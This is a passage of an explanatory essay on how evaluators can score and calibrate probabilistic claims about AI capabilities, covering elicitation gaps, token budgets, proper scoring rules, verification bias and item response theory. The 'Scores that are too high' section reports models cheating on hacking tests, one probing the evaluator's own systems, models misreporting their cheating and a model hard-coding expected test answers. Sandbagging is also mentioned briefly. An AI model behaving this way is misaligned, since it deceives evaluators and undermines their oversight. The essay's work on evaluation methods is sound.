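Some of this gap may have nothing to do with elicitation. Anthropic had modified the tasks, and warned that differences in its computer systems made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in the company's own set-up. Still, the gap between the two testers' scores was about ten times the gap between the two models. Anyone comparing Anthropic's score for the new model with METR's for the old one would have thought the new model was much worse.

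Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research changed even more. According to AI Lab Watch, the company first reported about 0.15, based on a single attempt, then recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, nevertheless concludes that the model had not reached any of DeepMind's critical capability levels.

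The lower DeepMind score counts as a miss only if the claim allows several attempts. Claims about this kind of work usually should, since a researcher can run several programs and keep the fastest.

### Tasks that take more than 10 million tokens

Evaluators now often give models tools and room to reason, so a gap as large as Project Zero's should be less common. But they can still miss an ability by stopping a run too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Older models tended to get stuck early, so a tight limit made little difference, but models from around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

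About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were too hard for the models at 10 million tokens but not at 50 million. In an extreme case, AISI later reported that no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even a thousand runs stopped at 10 million tokens could all have failed.

AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that one recent model would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about 40 minutes long with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 4 hours long with 50 million.

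The extra tokens weren't very expensive. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive one less than $60. But the total rises quickly when an evaluator has to repeat hundreds of tasks, so a limit is still necessary. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success should fall at first as the limit rises, because more runs succeed, and then rise once most of the extra money goes to hopeless runs. The limit with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, although a determined attacker may be willing to pay more.

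Larger token budgets don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. It also says its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. If a model's score was still rising when the run stopped, failure on a long task is weak evidence that the model can't do it.

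### Scores that are too high

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer running the test instead of the intended target. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

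Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads the transcripts by hand and uses another language model to look for cheating. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. But it says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

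Sometimes a model has a real ability and cheats anyway. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a training program seven times faster, while the human solution made it four times faster. The model then broke the program while making further changes, and inserted the expected answers so that the tests would pass. This final version was slower than its earlier one. A grader that checked only the final version would have accepted a broken program and missed the better one.

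Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, say that tests can overstate a model's ability, because answers to well-known tests often leak into training data and developers can train models on very similar tasks. They add that tests can also understate ability, for example when a capable model fails because it meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to block bots. They suggest running a few long, realistic tasks and letting a person clear such obstacles. In their first trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some login details. One success shows that the task is possible, but not how often the agent would manage it.

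False successes barely change the probability that a model that fails a test has the ability. Suppose 30 of 100 models have an ability, and a test reveals it in 18 of them. If 5% of the other 70 pass by cheating, a model that fails has about a 15% chance of having the ability, almost the same as if none had cheated. But a pass no longer proves the ability. About 3 or 4 of the 21 or 22 passes are false, so a model that passes has about an 84% chance of having it.

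A model may also underperform on purpose, and better tools or a larger budget may not fix a problem like that.

### Choosing a base rate

A retest is more likely to become well known if it overturns the original result, so someone who read only the well-known retests would think that tests miss most abilities. Suppose researchers retest 100 failures, and 10 of the retests overturn the original result. If they publish 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that confirm it, half of the published retests will report a missed ability, although only 10% of all the retests found one.

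Researchers also choose which tests to repeat. Glazunov and Brand picked one they thought was badly designed, so their result can't represent tests in general.

For most published failures, nobody knows what a retest would show. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers available in full, only 18% gave the date of the test, and only 21% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Readers of such papers can easily mistake a weak set-up for a limit of the technology, but Gringras and Salahshoor say they can't tell which results would change on a retest.

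The most useful figures come from studies that repeat a whole set of tests and report every result. AISI's 8% is better evidence than a famous case of a test result being reversed, because AISI measured success across its chosen tasks as the budget grew and published the curve. But the 8% is a share of all the tasks, and an evaluator needs the share of the model's abilities that the smaller budget missed.

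Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks within 10 million tokens and another 8 with more. The smaller budget missed 8 of the 68 tasks the model could do (12%), so its detection probability was at most 88%. Those 8 tasks also made up 20% of the 40 failures at that budget. The evaluator can use the 88% in the formula for updating on a failed test. The 20% already accounts for the failure, so using it as the starting probability would count the failure twice.

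Even the 12% is probably too low. The larger budget may have missed abilities as well, and AISI wasn't trying to find every better prompt or tool. On the other hand, hacking tasks gain more from larger budgets than some other tasks do. The figures below allow for these things. They are rough judgements, and they apply to tasks that take many steps:

| Test | Detection probability | A failure lowers 30% to |
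|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools, no room to reason | 10% | 28% |
| Good tools and several attempts, but a tight budget | 70% | 11% |
| The same, with a budget at which scores have stopped rising | 80% | 8% |
| The same, plus fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar tasks | 90% | 4% |

The last figure is no higher because fine-tuning failed against circuit-breaking and nobody knows how closely natural abilities resemble simple locks. An evaluator with no correct solutions to train the model on should stay at 80% or below.

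The detection probability should also depend on how close the model came to succeeding. It should be lower if the model completed most of the steps before running out of tokens, because a slightly better set-up might be enough for it to finish, and it could be higher if the model couldn't complete even the first step with good tools.

An evaluator with a record of past tests can replace these guesses with an estimate. It could pick 50 cases at random from the tests that models failed, retest the same models with the best current methods, and publish every result. If the retests found the ability in 5 of the 50 cases, the estimated rate of missed abilities would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. That range is wide, but surprising cases would no longer be overrepresented.

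## How can a claim be scored when absence is never proved?

An evaluator who has published a few hundred probabilities about finished models will want to know how good they were, and so will the people who relied on them. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that weather forecasters would "play the system" by forecasting whatever earned the best marks instead of what they expected. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives them no reason to do so. The score also works for capability claims if somebody eventually finds out whether each claim was true. Somebody can find out that a model has an ability by seeing it demonstrated, but no test can show for certain that the model lacks it.

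### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score of a claim is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A claim given a 30% probability scores 0.49 if it is true and 0.09 if it is false. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.

A scoring rule is proper if people expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose an evaluator believes q but reports p. The expected Brier score is:

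q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = q. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, someone who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%.

Log loss is −log p if the claim is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. An evaluator who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a loss of −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only when p = q, so log loss is also proper.

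The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose a model turns out to have an ability that one evaluator put at 5% and another at 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.90 and almost 1.00, while their log losses, using natural logarithms, are 3.0 and 6.9. An evaluator who said 0% would have an infinite log loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar-flare forecasts, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's had an infinite average log loss, although their average Brier score was better than Trinity College Dublin's. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected log loss because it treats a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". For capability claims the penalty seems less unfair, since a failed test never justifies 0%. But one careless entry could make the average log loss infinite for a record of several hundred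 claims, so it would be sensible not to accept 0% or 100% at all.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also explain that almost any proper score is a weighted average of simpler scores, each for one decision threshold. In the earlier example, safeguards cost 1 unit and prevented 20 units of harm, so they were worth having when the probability was above 5%. Needless safeguards waste 1 unit, and leaving out necessary ones loses a net 19. The simple score for the 5% threshold penalises these two mistakes in the same 1 to 19 ratio. It shouldn't be the only score, because it treats 6% and 90% the same. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss puts much more weight on those near 0% and 100%. Rule-out claims usually matter at low thresholds, so log loss is worth reporting beside the Brier score.

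### Separating calibration from discrimination

An average Brier score can be bad because the evaluator's numbers are too high or too low, or because the evaluator can't tell which models have the ability. Grouping the claims by stated probability separates these problems:

average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of claims and the share of that group that was true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, r. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), so it depends on the claims and not on the evaluator.

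Suppose three evaluators judge the same 100 claims, of which 30 are true, so the uncertainty is 0.21. Ana gives every claim a probability of 30%. Ben gives 60 claims a probability of 10%, and 6 of them are true. He gives the other 40 a probability of 60%, and 24 of them are true. Carla sorts the claims into the same two groups as Ben but gives the first group 1% and the second 90%.

| Evaluator | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
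|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Carla | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.191 |

Carla is badly overconfident but still scores better than Ana, who is perfectly calibrated. Someone with Carla's record could also correct her future forecasts by changing each 90% to 60%, but nobody could extract any information from Ana's. Brier gives an example with real forecasts and the same base rate, with rain on three of ten occasions. Those forecasts scored 0.095 on the modern scale, compared with 0.21 for saying 30% every time.

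Evaluators rarely stick to the same few probabilities, so an analyst has to group similar ones, and the choice of groups can change the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues set the groups with a fixed procedure that merges neighbouring probabilities whenever the share of true claims would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises.

### Scoring a forecast of the success rate

An evaluator may prefer to forecast the success rate itself, for example by saying "I'm 90% sure that it's below 40%." The 40% is the evaluator's 90% quantile. The usual score, the pinball loss, is 0.9 times the error if the actual rate is above the quantile and 0.1 times the error if it is below. If the model's actual rate is 60%, the loss is 18 points, and if it is 20%, the loss is 2.

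This lopsided penalty gives evaluators the best expected score when they report the quantile they actually believe. Raising the quantile by one point adds 0.1 to the penalty if the actual rate is below it and subtracts 0.9 if the actual rate is above it. The expected changes cancel out when the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is below the quantile. For other quantiles, the weights change to match.

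The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can score a whole distribution. It adds up the Brier scores of the claim "the rate is at most x" over every threshold x. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for quantities of this kind. If the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the size of the error.

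The evaluator in the competition problem gave a 50% probability to a success rate near zero, 30% to a rate of 2% and 20% to a rate of 60%. If the rate is really 2%, the evaluator scores 0.028, slightly worse than the 0.020 of someone who simply said zero. If it is 60%, the evaluator scores 0.38 and the other person 0.60. By the evaluator's own probabilities, the expected score is 0.098 for reporting them honestly and 0.126 for saying zero.

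### When only successes get settled

All these scores can be computed only once we know whether the claim was true. If a model attacks a simulated plant as often as the claim requires, the claim is true, but if it fails, the claim remains open because somebody may later find a better prompt. The obvious approach is to score the settled claims and wait for the rest.

Scoring only the claims that turn out to be true makes every low probability look wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives 10% to each of 100 claims, and 10 of them are true. On those 10 claims, the evaluator's average Brier score is 0.81 (lower is better), while a rival who gave 90% to every claim scores 0.01. Over all 100 claims, the evaluator scores 0.09 and the rival 0.73.

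*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in how the public judges disaster forecasts. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter, and the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. Lerch and colleagues simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the information and another who added 2.5 to every forecast. Across all cases, the first had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. Among cases where the outcome was in the highest 5%, their average errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the exaggerator seemed better. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect a review only after a catastrophe are tempted to exaggerate, because they face no penalty for it.

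Grouping claims by the probability the evaluator assigned, and counting every claim in each group, corrects that bias. But the evaluator then has to decide how to count the failures, and counting them all as absences causes the opposite error.

Suppose an evaluator gives 25% to 40 claims and is perfectly calibrated, so 10 of the models have the ability in question. A retest finds 60% of the abilities that are there. It produces 6 successes instead of 10, which is 15% of the claims, and the evaluator looks too alarmed. A complacent colleague who gave all 40 claims 15% gets a better Brier score:

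| Stated probability | Score from the retest | Score from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1375 | 0.1875 |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 0.1975 |

The Brier score is still proper here, but it rewards an honest probability that *the retest will succeed*. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the model has the ability, and a 60% chance that the retest will find it if so. An evaluator who understands the scoring will report 25% × 60% = 15%, which will mislead readers who take it as the probability that the model has the ability.

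If the retest's detection probability is known, the score can be repaired. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to adjust any proper score for a test with known error rates, so that on average it equals the score from the truth. For a test that misses 40% of abilities and never reports a false success, a failure keeps its ordinary score of p². A success scores:

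[(1 − p)² − 0.4p²] / 0.6

In the example, this gives 0.1875 for the evaluator and 0.1975 for the colleague, exactly the scores they would get if the truth were known. The adjusted score for a single claim can be negative or greater than 1, so only averages are meaningful, and they become noisier as the test gets weaker.

The larger difficulty is knowing whether the retest finds 60% of abilities. Six successes out of 40 imply that 19% of the models have the ability if the retest finds 80% of abilities, and 30% if it finds half. The evaluator's estimate of 25% would be too high in the first case and too low in the second. The formula also assumes that the retest is equally likely to miss every ability, but the abilities that are hardest to bring out are probably also the ones that evaluators rate as unlikely.

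### Patients who never had the biopsy

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. To measure how well a scan detects cancer, they need biopsies to establish which patients have it. Doctors mostly order biopsies when the scan looks abnormal, so the cancers the scan missed stay hidden.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

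In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that assumes the untested patients in each group are like the tested ones. About 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two-thirds) would then have cancer, as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans (an eighth). The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The bias is easy to overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

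Evaluators make the same mistake when they investigate every surprising success but file the failures away. The correction is to retest some of the failures thoroughly and apply the result to the rest. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that this depends on the retested cases being typical of the others. In medicine they often aren't, because doctors choose whom to test partly on suspicion. Evaluators can choose at random, which makes the assumption safe. Retesting also doesn't hurt a model, whereas a patient with a normal scan has good reason to refuse a biopsy. In some cancers, the surgeon wouldn't know where to cut. Evaluators have a similar problem, since a failed run may not show which prompt or tool would have worked.

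When retests find few missed cases, each one can change the corrected figure a lot. If the 40 biopsies in the example had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. In a real study of a test for cervical cancer, the corrected figure was 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. An evaluator who retests 40 failures and finds no hidden abilities should not conclude that the original test detects every ability.

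De Groot and colleagues describe another problem, using a study of a simple elbow test meant to rule out fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who passed mostly got a telephone call about a week later. The researchers pooled the results. After correction to a single standard, the X-ray, the test no longer met the 97% target for ruling out fractures. Scores for capability claims could easily have the same problem if outside experts retest some models for months and the rest are judged only by whether users discover anything. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each standard separately.

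### Setting a date and a budget

The simplest way to make every claim resolvable is to specify a named team, a deadline and a budget, as in the earlier claim about 20 simulated attacks. Once the team has run the test, the claim is either true or false, and ordinary scores apply. Anthropic's Claude 3 estimates had a similar limit of three months of better elicitation.

The drawback is that the probability now depends on the team as well as the model. A probability of 5% might reflect a weak model or a weak team. Readers can separate the two if the evaluator gives both the probability that the model has the ability and the probability that the test would detect it if it is there, although the result can only be used to score the product of the two.

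### Leaving a claim open

Some claims have no natural deadline, and testing may stop early for unplanned reasons. Medical trials have the same problem because some patients are still alive when a trial ends, and the researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such observations right-censored and have ways of using them without assuming how much longer the patients lived. For a capability, "survival" would mean that nobody has yet demonstrated it, and time could be measured in months since release or tokens used.

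*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) scores a forecast only on what it implied about the observed period. Suppose F(c) is the stated probability of a demonstration by time c. If testing stops at c without a success, the log loss is −log(1 − F(c)). In the earlier token example, the evaluator gave 15% at 100 million tokens and 40% at a billion. If the test stops at 100 million without success, the loss is −log 0.85, or about 0.16. Someone who gave 15% at 100 million but 95% at a billion would get the same score, because the test stopped before the range where the two forecasts differ.

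The Brier score needs more care when developers withdraw some models early. Suppose evaluators gave 100 models a 20% chance each of showing an ability within a year, and developers withdrew half of them after six months for commercial reasons. Ten of the 100 show the ability in the first six months, five from each half, and another five do so later among the 50 that remain. Dropping the 45 unresolved cases makes the forecasts look too low, because 15 of the other 55 models, or 27%, showed the ability. This overstates the success rate because an early success counts even if the developer later withdrew the model, while a failure counts only if the model stayed for the full year.

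Jonkers and colleagues correct this by weighting each success by the chance that a model still under test at that point would have stayed in testing for the full year. The ten early successes count as half each and the five late ones count fully, which makes 10. Adding the 40 models that lasted the year without succeeding brings the total to 50, so the success rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

Their method requires that testing stop for reasons unrelated to the answer, after accounting for known facts about the model. If a developer withdraws a model because it has begun to look dangerous, the remaining models are no longer typical. The weights must also come from the record of when testing stopped. In experiments, scores with weights calculated from the forecast itself sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the correct one.

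Ordinary survival analysis assumes that everyone dies eventually, but many models will never do a given task however long people try. Cancer researchers have "cure models" for patients who never relapse. If a share a of the models has the ability and S(t) is the chance that such an ability is still hidden at time t, the share of models with no demonstration by then is:

(1 − a) + a · S(t)

If the curve flattens out, its final level estimates the share that lacks the ability. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that a cure model describes proportions and doesn't identify which patients are cured. Proportions are enough for calibration, because checking a group of 25% claims requires only the share of them that are true.

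The estimate is unreliable if follow-up was too short, because "never" and "not yet" then look the same. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues plot survival in a leukaemia trial that lasted more than seven years. The full curve is flat at the end, with no events for over a year, but it is still falling if the data are cut off after one year. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) treats follow-up as sufficient if the chance of a later event is below a threshold chosen in advance.

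Unlike leukaemia, an AI model's measured abilities can change when a researcher has a good idea, so a flat curve may only mean that people have run out of ideas. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on Meta's buffer-overflow tests until a better set-up, Naptime, raised its score to 1.00. A fixed deadline and budget therefore seem the best basis for routine scoring, with thorough retests of randomly chosen claims to estimate how many abilities the routine tests miss. Survival methods are most useful for claims whose tests ended at different times.

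### How many claims it takes

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 20 independent claims a 30% chance of being true, and only two come true. If the evaluator is calibrated, two or fewer will come true only about 3.5% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that 30% was too high. But this check often misses a real error. If the claims come true 15% of the time, half as often as stated, there is still a 60% chance that three or more of the 20 will come true and the evidence against the 30% estimate will be weaker.

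Small errors and small probabilities take far more claims. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level:

| Stated probability | Actual rate | Independent claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 150 |
| 5% | 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | more than 1,000 |

The bottom row is a problem for safety. Whether a dangerous ability has a 1% or a 2% probability may decide whether expensive safeguards are worthwhile, but evaluators are unlikely to have a thousand independent claims of that kind. They have to base such probabilities more on evidence about the tests, such as how often they find planted abilities, than on a track record.

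Claims about the same model carry less information about calibration than the same number of independent claims. If an evaluator makes m claims about each model, and ρ is the correlation between claims about the same model, then n claims carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 claims about each of ten models and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 claims are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. A new prompting method that works on all ten models would correlate claims across models and reduce this number further. One way round the problem is to ask for a probability distribution over how many of the 20 tasks the model can do, and to score that once. This also gives credit to an evaluator who realises that the model will probably do either nearly all of the tasks or hardly any, which 20 separate probabilities can't express.

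### Who runs the settling test?

A developer that both makes the claims and runs the test can improve its score by testing badly. Suppose 25% of its claims are true. With a perfect test, a developer that gives every claim 25% has an average Brier score of 0.1875. With a test that finds only a tenth of the abilities, 2.5% of the claims appear true, and giving every claim 2.5% scores 0.024. The developer looks nearly eight times better, though it knows nothing more about its models. Splitting the score into its components would show that discrimination is zero in both cases, but not that the measured base rate is a tenth of the true one.

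An outside tester should therefore run the test, preferably with a reward for finding abilities. The tester should also include some models with planted abilities, to check how likely the test is to detect an ability that is present. The tester will need access to the same weights a year or two later, so the developer has to keep them after retiring the model.

Changing the threshold can have a similar effect to weak testing. Suppose a developer assigns a 10% probability to each of 100 claims, and 20 prove true. If it then revises its danger levels and declares 10 of the true claims obsolete, 10 of the remaining 90 are true, or 11%, and the developer looks very well calibrated. A developer may have an honest reason to change the threshold, such as old tasks having leaked into training data. The old claim should still be settled as written, unless the developer listed that reason in advance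 as grounds for voiding it, and the new threshold should get a new claim with its own probability.

### Scoring people against each other

Some questions may never get a satisfactory test because one would be unethical or cost too much. Economists have designed methods for such cases, known as peer prediction, that pay people based on how their answers compare with one another's.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people give their probabilities one at a time, each seeing all the earlier ones. After every answer there is a fixed chance that the market closes. It then pays most participants according to how much closer they moved the probability to the final participant's answer, and pays the last few a flat fee. The final answer stands in for the truth because the person giving it has seen everyone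 else's answers as well as their own evidence. Each participant's best strategy is to answer honestly, provided everyone else does.

The proof assumes that participants start from the same prior beliefs and that, given the truth, their evidence is independent. That independence is doubtful when they have all read the same company report and tried the same prompts. Peer prediction in general also has equilibria in which everyone gives the same uninformative answer. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their market to pay nothing in that case, but they describe the experimental results for such methods as mixed. Liu and Chen cite experiments with an earlier method in which people settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

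Their own method estimates people's error rates from how often two or three of them agree, then applies the adjusted score described above. On data from a large forecasting competition, its scores came close to participants' true Brier scores without using the actual outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) tests a similar technique on predictions of art prices. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, rewarding a model's answer when it helps another model predict a third model's answer.

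These methods can identify well-informed people when the answers are missing, but they can't detect a mistake that everybody shares. If no one has thought of the prompt that unlocks an ability, evaluators who all say 2% will score very well. *Evidence Markets* (2026) may offer a more promising approach for capability claims. It settles a market by evidence that outsiders can inspect and lets people submit evidence without betting, so a transcript of the model using the ability would count for more than any number of confident opinions.

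### What a public register would record

Most of the distortions in this section arise because someone decides which claims count, or what the claims meant, after the result is known. A public register could prevent much of this if evaluators had to enter their claims before the test that would settle them began.

| Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint, tasks, success level, budget and deadline | Arguments over what the claim meant |
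| The probability, its author, the date and the evidence the author had seen | Hindsight, and credit for repeating a known result |
| Who will run the test, and its estimated detection probability | Mistaking a weak test for a weak model |
| The permitted reasons for voiding the claim | Quietly dropping embarrassing claims |
| Every result, including failures and tests that nobody ran | Scoring only the successes |
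| A lottery for thorough retests | Verification bias |
| The groups in which the claims will be scored | Searching for a flattering or damning subset |

When an evaluator changes a probability, the old entry should remain visible. An evaluator who says 10% in January and 80% the day before the test has learned something in between. Averaging the two estimates or keeping only the later one would hide how useful the January estimate was.

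A developer that chooses its own claims could fill the register with easy ones, such as that its chatbot can't run a steelworks, and get a very high average score. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who judged the same claims, and an outside body should choose at least some of those claims. Some tasks will be too dangerous to publish. For these, the evaluator can deposit the full text with a trusted body and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.

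## Can calibrated probabilities be computed from a model's other results?

One benchmark run can settle thousands of capability claims, whereas a register of claims about dangerous abilities would fill slowly. Each question tests one small claim, such as "this model answers question 4,107 correctly with this prompt." Researchers can fit a statistical method to some of a model's results, use it to estimate the probability of a correct answer to each of the other questions, and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

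A model's average score isn't enough to compute calibrated probabilities. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. Giving every question a 79.8% chance of success wouldn't separate easy questions from hard ones, and the figure might be badly wrong on a different test.

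### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, which test designers have used for human exams such as the SAT, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. Plain accuracy, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, treats all questions equally, even those that nearly every model gets right. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, the probability of success is:

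σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 0% or 100% as the gap between them grows.

Suppose three tasks have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, already estimated from other models' results, and a new model solves the first two and fails the third. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number, which is two. At an ability of 1.8, the probabilities of success on the three tasks are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to two. For an untried task with a difficulty of 3, the predicted probability of success is σ(1.8 − 3) = σ(−1.2), or 23%.

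Three results provide very little information about the model, though. An approximate 95% interval for its ability runs from −0.8 to 4.4, so the probability for the new task could be anywhere from 2% to 80%. If the model had tried 150 tasks with the same pattern of results, the range would be 17% to 30%.

The difficulties are uncertain too. Human exams can have very large samples of test-takers, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* warns that difficulties fitted from tens or hundreds of AI models can be much less precise. Some versions also give each question a discrimination parameter, which lets some questions be more informative than others (*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, 2026). This parameter multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so a value of 2 would lower the 23% to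 8%.

A more basic limitation is that the standard method estimates a task's difficulty from the results of models that have already tried it, so it cannot be used for a task that no model has attempted.

### Intervals for a test of ten tasks

When a model fails all ten tasks in a test, the usual margin-of-error formula gives a success rate of 0%, plus or minus 0%. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes research that found such formulas unreliable for tests of up to 100 items and recommended Bayesian intervals, which worked well with a suitable prior.

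A hierarchical Bayesian model gets its prior from other tests. It treats the success rates on several tests as draws from one common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. For example, an AI model might solve none of the ten tasks on a new hacking test but 20% of the tasks on other hacking tests, with results that vary widely from test to test. Those other results might count as five extra tasks, one of them solved. The estimate for the new test is then (0 + 1) / (10 + 5), or about 7%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 23%. If the other results had all been close to 20%, they would count for more, perhaps as fifty tasks with ten solved, and the estimate would be 17%. A full calculation would also allow for uncertainty about the common distribution, which widens the interval.

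The same approach stops a small test from deciding a comparison between models. In an invented example in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), two models each get exactly half the questions right on tests of 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On a third test, of 200 questions, the first gets 100 right and the second 115. A simple average of the three scores puts the second model 2.5 percentage points ahead because of those 15 extra correct answers. A hierarchical model pulls the second model's 57.5% on the small test towards its results on the other two.

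*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package for AI evaluation, prefers non-Bayesian methods, partly because users find priors hard to construct and some of the Bayesian intervals it tested were too wide. The evaluator must also judge which tests are related. If the ten hacking tasks need a skill that none of the other tests required, the 20% is weak evidence about them, and the 7% is probably too high.

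### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues rate what a task requires so that they can predict results on it before anyone has tried it. They wrote 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with written descriptions and examples for every level. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with the consensus of five people.

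They then ran 15 models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of about 4 and sometimes 5.

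Using several scales helps explain results that a single ability would not. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, demands less reasoning than an easier set of olympiad problems, but the same model did slightly worse on it because it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Researchers who look for underlying abilities directly in the results disagree about how many there are. Zhou and colleagues cite one analysis that found three and another that found only one.

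For the predictions, they trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to turn a question's ratings into a probability of success. They measured calibration error by grouping the predictions and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

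| Questions predicted | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

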